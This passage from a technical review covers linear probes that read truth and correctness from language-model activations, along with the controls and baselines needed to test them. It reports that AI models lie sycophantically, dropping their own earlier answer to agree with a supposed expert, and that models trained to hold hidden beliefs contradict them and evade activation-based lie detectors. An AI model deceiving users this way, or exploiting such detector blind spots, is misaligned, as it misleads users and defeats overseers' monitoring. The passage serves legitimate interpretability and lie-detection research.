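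Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions, $t_G$ and $t_P$, to LLaMA3 8B and found the same structure in Gemma 7B and LLaMA2 13B. On topics left out of the fitting, $t_G$ classified both affirmative and negated statements well, while $t_P$ was right on the affirmative ones but wrong on nearly all the negated ones. Two dimensions accounted for over 60% of the variation related to truth, and adding statements with "and" or "or" did not produce an important third dimension. But true and false statements about cities could still be separated after the researchers removed both directions, so the activations also contained features that track truth within a single topic.

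The researchers then built a classifier from $t_G$ and a correction for whether the statement is negated. On new topics it was 94% accurate, the same as logistic regression trained on the same mixture. It did somewhat better than logistic regression on statements with "and" or "or" (75% against 70%), and much better on lies the model told in role-play, such as when it played an estate agent who conceals a termite problem because he needs a sale. On 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful replies from the role-play scenarios, the classifier was 95% accurate and logistic regression 79%. This set is small and comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, but the training data included no text of this kind.

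### Early layers and weaker models

Bürger and colleagues read LLaMA3 8B at layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of four small models. Their main results are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on other such statements. On negated city statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked well on the negated statements too.

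Over the same layers, $t_G$ overtakes $t_P$. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 $t_G$ was ahead and $t_P$ was shrinking. The algebra predicts roughly this pattern, with reversal while $t_P$ is larger and recovery once $t_G$ overtakes it. The model seems to match the city with the country first and process "not" several layers later. Bürger and colleagues' description of two comparable directions therefore applies to only one stage of the model's processing. A researcher who chooses a layer by accuracy on familiar statements could easily choose one that is too early.

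Depth can't explain every reversal, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes read layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. The model itself may also matter. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test from affirmative to negated statements on six topics. The probes failed on all six in Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on four in both Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in its instruction-trained version. Once the model was capable enough, the type of probe made little difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models. Their test was lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. However, they read Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12, close to the crossover, so probes at a deeper layer might have succeeded on more topics.

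Other kinds of transfer in the 8B model were better. Probes trained on single claims, affirmative and negated, ranked true statements above false ones better than chance in every set of statements joined by "and" or "or". They also worked on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, where wrong worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference. Probes trained on the simple statements generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself, which suggests that factual statements and exam answers have something in common inside the model.

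In a practical test, Bao and colleagues used a probe to filter the same model's answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. About 55% of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those it accepted were right. That means it rejected only about a third of the wrong answers, along with about 7% of the right ones.

### More steps and different instructions

Judging a city statement requires recalling one fact. Poulis and colleagues also built tasks that need more steps, and for each task they measured how much of the variation in layer 25 activations lay along that task's own truth direction.

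| Task | Example | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | 17.0% |
| Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | 13.6% |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| Counting, two cities | Both of these cities are in France | 3.3% |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly two of these five cities are in Germany | 1.1% |
| Counting, six cities | Two of these six are in Germany and one in Greece | 1.1% |
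| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

At this layer, a probe trained on single facts carried over well to negated facts and pairs of facts, but poorly to counting over more than two cities. Counting two cities is a special case because a model can check each one without keeping a tally. A probe trained on the two-city task had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city task, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city task itself. So truth was harder to read in the longer task and lay along a different direction. Performance dropped as soon as the list had three cities.

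In tests by Poulis and colleagues, the number of steps mattered more than the subject. A probe trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest city tasks, but did much worse on sums with two operations. A probe trained on two-operation sums scored below 0.65 on sums with three. A likely reason is that the model has to finish the calculation by the last token without writing out the steps, and a probe can't find a result that the model has not worked out. But the researchers did not test whether the models could answer these questions when asked, and the harder statements are also longer.

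Instructions also changed the direction. With "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for the three simplest city tasks were almost at right angles to those for the bare statements. Probes trained on bare statements failed at some layers when the question was present. Other wordings of the question gave similar directions. The question without "Answer:" changed little, and a nonsense sentence with "Answer:" caused a smaller shift, so the full effect needed both parts. Asking for an evaluation also improved some transfers. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on two-operation sums had transferred weakly to the simple city tasks, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 with the instructions. In the Gemma models, the counting probes benefited more.

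### The same claim in different words

When a probe fails on a new kind of statement, the information may still be in the activations, in a form the probe was not trained to detect. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, addressed this by training new probes on the altered statements as well as testing on them. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated statements into French and Spanish, and inserted negations. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

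For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the AUROC on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements was at least 0.96. It fell as the typos, punctuation and reordering made the text less probable to the model. Translation lowered the AUROC more than its effect on probability would suggest. The decline was about as steep for MMLU questions that the model answered correctly as for the full set, so it was not limited to facts the model lacked. Size did not help, since Llama 3.1 70B degraded fastest of the models on Azaria and Mitchell's statements and Gemma 3 4B slowest.

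Negation hardly affected the retrained probes. This fits the two-direction account, in which true and false negated statements separate along $t_G - t_P$ instead of $t_G + t_P$. The earlier failures on "not" therefore came from what the probe had learned, whereas typos seem to make truth harder to recover from the activations at all. Haller and colleagues interpret this as fragile knowledge, but the model may also read corrupted text less well, since a typo in a name can hide which city the statement is about. They acknowledge that some of their changes to the statements are unnatural. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested more ordinary variation in medical questions. Changing the style of language left the truth direction largely intact, but negation and a change of question set did not.

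### Kinds of truth and kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested five types of statement that differ in what makes them true: truths by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Peter Pan can fly") and judgments about whether an action is wrong. In Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, probes trained on any one type worked well on the others. For example, probes trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

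The same probes failed on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The first was sycophantic lying. The researchers recorded the model's answers to science questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model abandoned its first answer to agree with the expert. For the second kind, which they call expectation-inverted, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect false statements, so the researchers labelled the true statements as the lies.

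The second failure, an AUROC of 0.55 on the inverted set, suggests that the probes did not consistently follow either literal truth or the user's expectations. A probe that followed literal truth perfectly would score 0, because the labels are reversed, and one that followed the user's expectations perfectly would score 1. The sycophancy failure is more troubling because the model contradicted its own earlier answer, which a lie detector should catch.

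Post-training seems to make it harder for truth probes to carry over to sycophantic answers. Probes trained on four of the truth types (all but the ethical one) had an AUROC of 0.74 on these answers in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. Qwen models showed the same change only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison shows only that the two occur together.

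Role-play creates similar problems. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters answer questions as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and 13 other characters with false beliefs. They tested eight existing linear probes, and many failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt. To find out why, the researchers built three tests in which truth conflicted with another feature. One test asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets and offered "(13)", correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", wrong but in the right format. In the other two, truth conflicted with the answer's probability or with a character's private belief. Every existing probe failed at least one test. A new linear probe passed all three after training on simple facts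 and on answers that conflicted with instructions, so the choice of training data explains at least some of the failures.

Larger models only partly solve the problem. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The detectors got better at catching lies elicited by a prompt as the models became more capable. But the activation probes did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and contradict them.

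### Several notions of truth, or one that training misses?

These results could mean that a model has many separate notions of truth. That would explain why transfer from facts to sycophantic answers was at chance level, and why city-specific features remained after Bürger and colleagues removed their two directions. It does not easily explain the 0.99 result between definitions and empirical facts, or why an arithmetic probe works on cities, since a direction specific to arithmetic should be useless there.

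The other reading is that a general truth direction exists, but training on a narrow set of statements finds a mixture of that direction and another feature. Negation is the clearest example, because the other feature is known and training on a mix of statements removes it. This reading could explain sycophancy only if another feature cancelled the general direction there. It doesn't explain why truth is hard to recover from corrupted text or long counting tasks even after retraining.

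Ying and colleagues support a combination, in which general directions coexist with specialised ones. Part of their evidence is that a probe trained on all their domains together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single domain. But separate notions would allow this too. Suppose each kind of statement $k$ has its own direction $d_k$, all at right angles, so that its centred activations are $\tau d_k$. A probe that adds up all the directions gives

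$$\Bigl(\sum_j d_j\Bigr)\cdot \tau d_k = \tau\,\|d_k\|^2$$

which has the right sign for every kind, although no two kinds share anything. Nor can a direction that succeeds on the expectation-inverted set as well as the others be following literal truth alone, since the labels in that set are reversed.

Angles between probes are another common argument for separate notions, and Ying and colleagues show that they can mislead. Activations in their data vary along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can disagree wildly in the remaining dimensions without this affecting any classification. The researchers therefore weighted the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test activations:

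$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The covariance-weighted cosine between two probes is the correlation between their scores on the test statements. For example, suppose the probes are (1, 10) and (1, −10), and the activations have variance 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.98, so the probes seem to point in opposite directions. But the weighted cosine is +0.98, and the probes rank statements almost identically.

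The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. A strong relationship is expected, because a probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, and any probe whose scores correlate with its scores will also do well. Still, the result shows that the ordinary cosine is a less reliable guide to transfer. For example, Poulis and colleagues used ordinary cosines when they found near right angles between prompts, so the drops in transfer they measured are better evidence of a real change than the angles are.

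Erasing information gives more direct evidence of partial sharing. Ying and colleagues removed everything a linear probe could use to classify one type of truth, then trained new probes on the other types. These probes were still perfect on their own type and carried over to some others, but failed on the rest, so the types must overlap to different degrees. After the researchers removed the directions that several domains shared, each domain still had directions that worked for it and almost nowhere else. In a steering test, these specialised directions changed the model's answers more usefully than the shared ones did.

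The decisive test of a general truth direction is whether it works on kinds of statement absent from training. Ying and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25 percentage points of accuracy on new datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred robustly. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) also reports that recent work found gains from joint training, but it treats the number of dimensions involved as an open question. Varied training data make a probe less likely to depend on a feature such as $t_P$, but only if they include cases where that feature does not match the statement's truth.

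## Does a probe read more than the question and the answer already reveal?

The probes described so far mostly classified statements that researchers had written. To catch a model's own mistakes, a probe has to predict whether the answer the model just gave is right. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested whether probes can do this on the base and instruction-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They had the models give free-form answers to questions from ten datasets, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained linear probes to predict the mark from a single activation.

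The choice of token mattered a great deal. Probes worked best at the last token of the words that determine whether the answer is right, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". The table gives AUROCs for the instruction-trained models on trivia, Winobias (a test of what pronouns refer to) and maths.

| Signal | Mistral: trivia | Mistral: Winobias | Mistral: maths | Llama: trivia | Llama: Winobias | Llama: maths |
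|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Model's own verdict on its answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe at the answer scores highest in every comparison, but it had the advantage of training on labelled answers from the same dataset, which the two output signals did not. The probe at the end of the question is harder to interpret. It does well before the model has written a word, and it may detect that the model knows the answer, or only that the question is of an easy kind.

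### How a probe can succeed without reading knowledge

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 easy questions correctly and 30 of 100 hard ones. A probe that detects only whether a question is easy scores every answer to an easy question 1 and every answer to a hard one 0. Pairing each of the 120 right answers with each of the 80 wrong ones gives 9,600 pairs. The probe ranks the right answer higher in 90 × 70 = 6,300 pairs and ties on another 3,000. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 7,800/9,600, or about 0.81, even though it uses no information about the individual answers.

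Many features can serve as proxies for difficulty. A model tends to do better on some topics than others, on famous people than on obscure ones, and on events from before the end of its training data than on later ones. Long answers may be wrong more often than short ones. The model's output probability is another possible proxy, and a probe can easily detect it because the model computes it from the final activation.

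In one sense a probe can never read more than the text reveals, since the model computes every activation from the text. But the model uses stored facts when it processes "Hartford", and a classifier that counts words has no such facts. A control therefore compares the probe with another way of predicting from the same text, and the result depends on how capable that other method is.

### Arbitrary labels

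A probe might also learn the task by itself, using the activations only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with ELMo, an early language model. Their probes labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. The activations cannot represent these labels, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

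| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes have similar accuracy, but the control task shows how much the larger one can memorise. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

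Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that this control is too unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is only memorising each word's label.

The control also has to change when the probe predicts correctness. Training and test sentences share many words, but a properly held-out question never appears in training, so memorising training questions shouldn't help. A researcher can shuffle the right and wrong labels among the training answers, and the probe's AUROC on new questions should then average 0.5. If it doesn't, something has probably leaked from the training set to the test set.

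Such leaks are easy to create. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that an earlier paper on the same model had inflated results because examples built from one source item were on both sides of the split. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by keeping all activations from one question on the same side, since activations from a single chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. Even when Kirin split the data by question, probes trained on shuffled labels picked one of the best candidate answers 33% to 42% of the time, when chance was 28%. Kirin could not explain this, and compared each real probe with its own shuffled version rather than with chance.

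However, shuffling the labels does not control for difficulty. It breaks the link between the labels and every feature of the questions, including difficulty, so the difficulty-only probe above would also fall to 0.5 and pass the test.

### The question alone

To check whether a probe is only picking up a question's difficulty or topic, a researcher can train a classifier on the question's text, using the same labels and split as the probe. A common choice is TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts. The classifier can also use known facts about the question, such as its category or length. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that, in small models, activations predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than the best baseline of this kind.

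The baseline can be as simple as a word count. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) probed for whether a passage contains the answer to a question. On RepLiQA, a set of questions about invented documents, their best probe of Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.996. They also trained control classifiers, some on the question's words and others only on the word counts of the question and passage. These controls exposed shortcuts in the dataset, so the 0.996 is weak evidence that the model had related the passage to the question.

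### Everything on the output side

A probe must outperform predictions based on the model's answer and its probabilities, as well as the question text, because all of these are available without opening the model. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probes' raw signal across 14 models. The rest could not be recovered from the output and depended on the model's architecture and training.

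Confidence is only one output signal, though. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined as many as they could before asking what the activations add. Their baseline $S^*$ has five blocks of information: which answer the model chose, surface features such as length, the text of the answer, generation signals, and the prompt. The generation signals include token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. With $H$ for the activations, the gain is

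$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \text{AUROC}(S^*)$$

They trained a logistic regression on each block, then a second regression that combined the five resulting scores. For comparison, they added a probe's score as a sixth input to the combined regression and kept everything else the same, including the data split.

Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to produce its catalogue number. They counted a response as wrong if it contained a number that does not exist, so a real number for the wrong technique could pass. In the multiple-choice task, the model had to pick the reference answer.

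| Model and task | Output side | Activations alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |
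| Llama, multiple choice, full response in baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 (0.0264 to 0.0515) |

The activations add the least information on the recall task, even though their results look strongest there. Their AUROC of 0.94 would normally count as strong evidence of internal knowledge, but for Qwen the catalogue number alone gave 0.983. The same numbers could appear in training and test responses, so a classifier could learn which numbers were invented.

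The last row explains the paper's headline figures of about 0.004 for recall and 0.039 for multiple choice. Llama usually explained its choice, but the original baseline included only the text of the chosen option. Adding the explanation improved the baseline and reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039. Qwen usually gave just a letter, and its gain hardly changed (0.028). Removing the generation signals increased the gain but made the combined detector worse, so a large gain can reflect a poor baseline.

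The difference between the two tasks mostly reflects how much room the baseline left for improvement. With the full response in the baseline, adding the activations closed about 14% of the gap to a perfect AUROC for both models on recall, and 16% to 17% on multiple choice. The activations therefore seem to hold a little information that the baseline lacks on both tasks.

The results also depended on how the researchers read the activations. For Qwen, turning each catalogue number into a statement that it exists, and probing that statement, raised the AUROC of the activations alone from 0.944 to 0.978, but raised the gain only to 0.0043. On multiple choice, replacing Qwen's linear probe with a small neural network cut the gain to 0.0045, with an interval that included zero. A small gain may therefore reflect a poor probe as well as a lack of information.

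Probes also have a practical advantage that these figures don't measure. Checking agreement between samples requires the model to answer several times, whereas a probe needs one pass. Even a probe that only duplicates what the outputs reveal could therefore give the same warning with less computation.

### A baseline that changed the conclusion

In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reversed their own conclusion, which shows how much the conclusion depends on the comparison. Their method takes the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers to 50 labelled questions, then answers a new multiple-choice question by picking the option whose activation lies furthest along this direction.

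An earlier version of the paper, *Correctness Is a Direction*, tested five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. It compared the direction with cloze scoring, which measures how probable the words of each answer option are, according to the model, when they follow the question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy was 48% with cloze scoring and 80% with the direction. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 29% to 80%. The paper concluded that models have information about correctness that doesn't reach their output.

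But cloze scoring is a poor way to find out what a model would answer, because the score depends on how likely the wording is. The revised version covers 12 models of up to 14.8 billion parameters and adds baselines that list the options with letters and compare the probabilities of the letters. The direction still beat cloze scoring in 34 of 36 combinations of model and knowledge benchmark, but it scored below the best lettered baseline in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. With 200 labelled questions instead of 50, the gap was still 8.2 to 12.8 points. The new title includes a question and the answer "Mostly Not", and the paper now treats the direction on these benchmarks as a readout of the answer the model was going to give anyway.

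TruthfulQA is the exception, because there the direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points, although the advantage disappeared in Qwen2.5 14B. A direction computed from the answers without their questions kept 96% of the accuracy, and it also worked on separate true and false statements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that most of the advantage comes from the truth of the answer text, which the outputs of larger models come to match. This is close to the truth directions of Marks and Tegmark, and it is the best evidence in the paper that activations can hold something the output doesn't. Still, the 96% result should be checked against a classifier of the answers' wording, in case popular myths have a recognisable style.

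### Right and wrong answers to the same question

A more direct way to control for difficulty is to sample several answers to the same question and compare a right one with a wrong one. The topic, date, difficulty and fame of the subject are then the same for both answers, so a probe that detects only difficulty would tie on every pair and score 50%.

Kirin did this with Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times on every token. The questions were logic puzzles that give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In an earlier test, the probe had read the activations just before the line that announces the final answer. Kirin checked the text and found that 56% of the usable answers to one set of questions had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been checking a written answer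 instead of predicting one.

The new test therefore used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only from responses that had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the same tokens. Most of that gain could be had from the number of steps in the proof and the length of the prompt, which together gave an AUROC of 0.686.

On 1,164 further questions, Kirin used a baseline that included token probabilities and six facts about each question. The baseline scored 0.681, the activations alone 0.683, and the two combined 0.734. Adding the activations to the baseline therefore raised the score by 0.053, but the interval for that gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109. Because the interval includes zero, it is unclear whether the gain holds across questions.

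In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. The probe was therefore detecting more than the difficulty of the question.

The probe may not have been detecting knowledge either. In 185 of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion sooner than the right one. The probe was correct on 76% of those pairs, but on only 52% of the other 52. Kirin interprets this as the model hurrying towards a wrong answer. The haste was also visible in the text. A TF-IDF classifier of the same 48 tokens got 75% of the 73 pairs right, about the same as the probe. Comparing answers to the same question removes clues in the question, but not those in the response.

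The result also hasn't been reproduced elsewhere so far. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the probe was correct on 53% of 253 pairs, and on a related model it was correct on 57% of 102 pairs. Both intervals included 50% as well as modest effects, so neither test is conclusive.

Kirin's earlier analysis contained a mistake that is hard to spot. The combined classifier compressed 24,576 activation values and a handful of output features together, which left the output features with 0.011% of the weight. As a result, the classifier labelled "both" behaved like one that used only the activations. Li and colleagues' design avoids this because every block enters the final comparison as a single score.

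### A new dataset

If a probe depends on clues peculiar to one dataset, it should fail on another. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes carried over only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. In other cases, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, the probes did no better than the model's output scores. Output scores are a demanding comparison because they need no training, so they don't have to transfer from one task to another.

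Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth. That is possible, and truth directions for different kinds of statement give it some support. But correctness probes could also fail to transfer between tasks because they have learned to detect difficulty. What makes a trivia question hard has little to do with what makes a maths problem hard, so a difficulty probe trained on one would fail on the other even if the model had a single notion of truth.

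Armstrong and colleagues report a similar boundary. In their revised version, directions from different knowledge benchmarks are similar, while the TruthfulQA direction is nearly at right angles to them. In the earlier version, the angle between directions predicted transfer poorly, as it did with truth probes. The directions from ARC-Challenge and from biology exam questions were nearly at right angles in Qwen2.5 1.5B, yet the ARC-Challenge direction raised that model's accuracy on the biology questions by 20 points over cloze scoring.

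A change of format alone can make a probe fail. The earlier version used the science direction, learned from short answers, to choose among five freely written answers to each trivia question. Its accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% from taking the model's most likely answer. Perfect choices among the five would have given 46.7%.

### A minimum test

These steps would let a researcher say whether a correctness probe adds anything, and to what.

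1. Fix the labels and the reading point before looking at results. Decide how to treat refusals and unfinished answers. If the claim is about prediction, read a sample of the text before the cut and confirm that it does not state the answer.
2. Keep all responses to a question, and all rewordings of it, on the same side of every split. Choose the layer, token and type of probe using training questions only.
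3. Shuffle the training labels and refit the probe many times. If the average AUROC on held-out questions is not close to 0.5, look for a leak before going further.
4. Train one text classifier on the question and another on the question plus the response, using the probe's labels and splits. Include a strong reader, such as a fine-tuned language model, as well as word counts.
5. Combine everything on the output side: the answer, its length, token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between samples. Report the AUROC of this baseline, of the probe, and of both together. Give the gain an interval by resampling whole questions, and check that the combined classifier really uses the baseline. Wrong answers can be the scarce resource: Kirin's interval of −0.006 to 0.109 came from 735 responses, of which only 59 were wrong.
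6. Sample several responses per question and compare right with wrong ones within each question. Run the text classifier from step 4 on the same pairs, and report how many pairs there are.
7. Freeze the probe and test it on a dataset that needs the same skill, then on one that needs a different skill. Compare it with untrained output scores on both. If it beats them only on the dataset it was trained on, claim only that it detects errors there.

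## Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe that passes all of these tests shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the rest of the model uses it. Later layers respond to only some directions in an activation. Suppose the model's answer depends on the activation $a$ only through $u \cdot a$, where $u$ is a fixed vector. Adding $\alpha d$ to the activation, where $d$ is a unit vector, changes $u \cdot a$ by $\alpha\,(u \cdot d)$, which is zero if $d$ is perpendicular to $u$. A probe along $d$ could still be perfectly accurate, because fitting a probe doesn't involve $u$.

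A probe can accurately predict a property from a direction that the model does not use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, predicted the birth years of 8,000 people from Llama 2 7B's activations at their names. Ordinary linear regression left only 6.7% of the variation unexplained. They then took the activation for someone born in, say, the 1920s and moved it along the probe's direction to the position for someone born in the 1980s. If the model used this direction, its predicted decade should have moved towards the 1980s. The mean squared error against the new decade was 13.7, the same as without the move. A direction optimised for its effect on the output lowered the error to 6.4, although it left 69% of the variation in birth year unexplained. The more accurate probe had therefore missed a direction that the model could use.

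The 6.7% figure is overly favorable, because a regression with 4,096 weights and 8,000 people would explain about half of the variation even in pure noise. But Emneby and colleagues found the same thing in a tiny transformer using every possible input, so sampling noise can't fully explain it.

Regression is prone to this because of how it sets its weights. If the activations vary along several uncorrelated directions, the weight on each one is

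$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here $c$ is the covariance between the target and the position along that direction, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activations along it, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights, which is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose the target has variance 1. One direction has variance 100 and covariance 5, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.05 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second direction, even though it explains only 1% of the target's variance and the first explains 25%. With $\lambda/n = 1$, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.001, so the probe points almost entirely along the first. On the birth-year task, a well-chosen penalty lowered the error from 13.7 to 7.1.

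### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation has to meet four conditions to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree.

Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Probes meet this condition on simple facts. But researchers can only check it on settled questions, where "true" coincides with other properties such as "true and easy to verify online".

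Coherence requires the beliefs to be logically consistent, to stay the same when a statement is reworded, and to extend to combinations of statements. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the probabilities of the two should sum to one. Training on negated statements largely fixed the early probes' trouble with "not", but statements with "and" or "or" remained harder. Coherence is not enough by itself, since CCS satisfied a version of it while tracking Alice's opinion rather than the truth.

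Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work in every domain. The evidence is mixed. Probes transfer very well from definitions to empirical facts, but almost not at all to sycophantic answers or long counting tasks. Herrmann and Levinstein include this condition partly for practical reasons. A model whose truth direction changed with every subject might still track truth, but researchers could not read its beliefs on a new subject.

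A model uses a representation if it relies on it, as one relies on a belief, when generating text. For example, a prompt might say that it is raining and offer an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes the model choose the newspaper, that is evidence of use. Use is hard to establish because a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. True beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would write different things. Ravfogel and colleagues' account of how truth directions arise suggests that a model might also use a truth signal to predict whether the next statement in a text will be true. It could do this without using the signal to answer questions.

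### Changing an activation

Researchers test whether a model uses what a probe finds by changing an activation and watching the output. Activation patching replaces an activation with one saved from a run on another prompt, then lets the later layers run as usual. Marks and Tegmark did this when they swapped activations between the Toronto and Chicago statements.

A researcher can also patch just the position along a single unit direction $v$, as in the birth-year test:

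$$a' = a + (v \cdot a_{\text{source}} - v \cdot a)\,v$$

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) applies this to pairs of questions, one asking whether A causes B and the other whether B causes A. If changing that one number flips the model's "yes" to "no", the probe's direction affects the answer.

A patch's effect depends on its location. Marks and Tegmark found influential activations in three places: the name of the city, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt. Those at the end of the prompt already encode the answer, so changing them would alter what the model writes without altering how it represents the statement.

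Steering adds a chosen vector instead of copying a value:

$$a' = a + \alpha d$$

When steering, the researcher chooses the direction $d$, the strength $\alpha$, the layer and the tokens. Patched values come from real prompts, but steering can push an activation to a point that no text would produce. A strong enough push in any direction will change the output. The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the result with those from random directions of the same size, and testing paraphrases and matched statements with reversed labels.

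### Making a model label false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark steered Llama 2 13B and 70B while the models labelled statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They added each probe's direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it for true ones. They scaled the direction so that adding it raised the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one.

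Their measure starts from $D$, the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements pushed towards truth, the effect is

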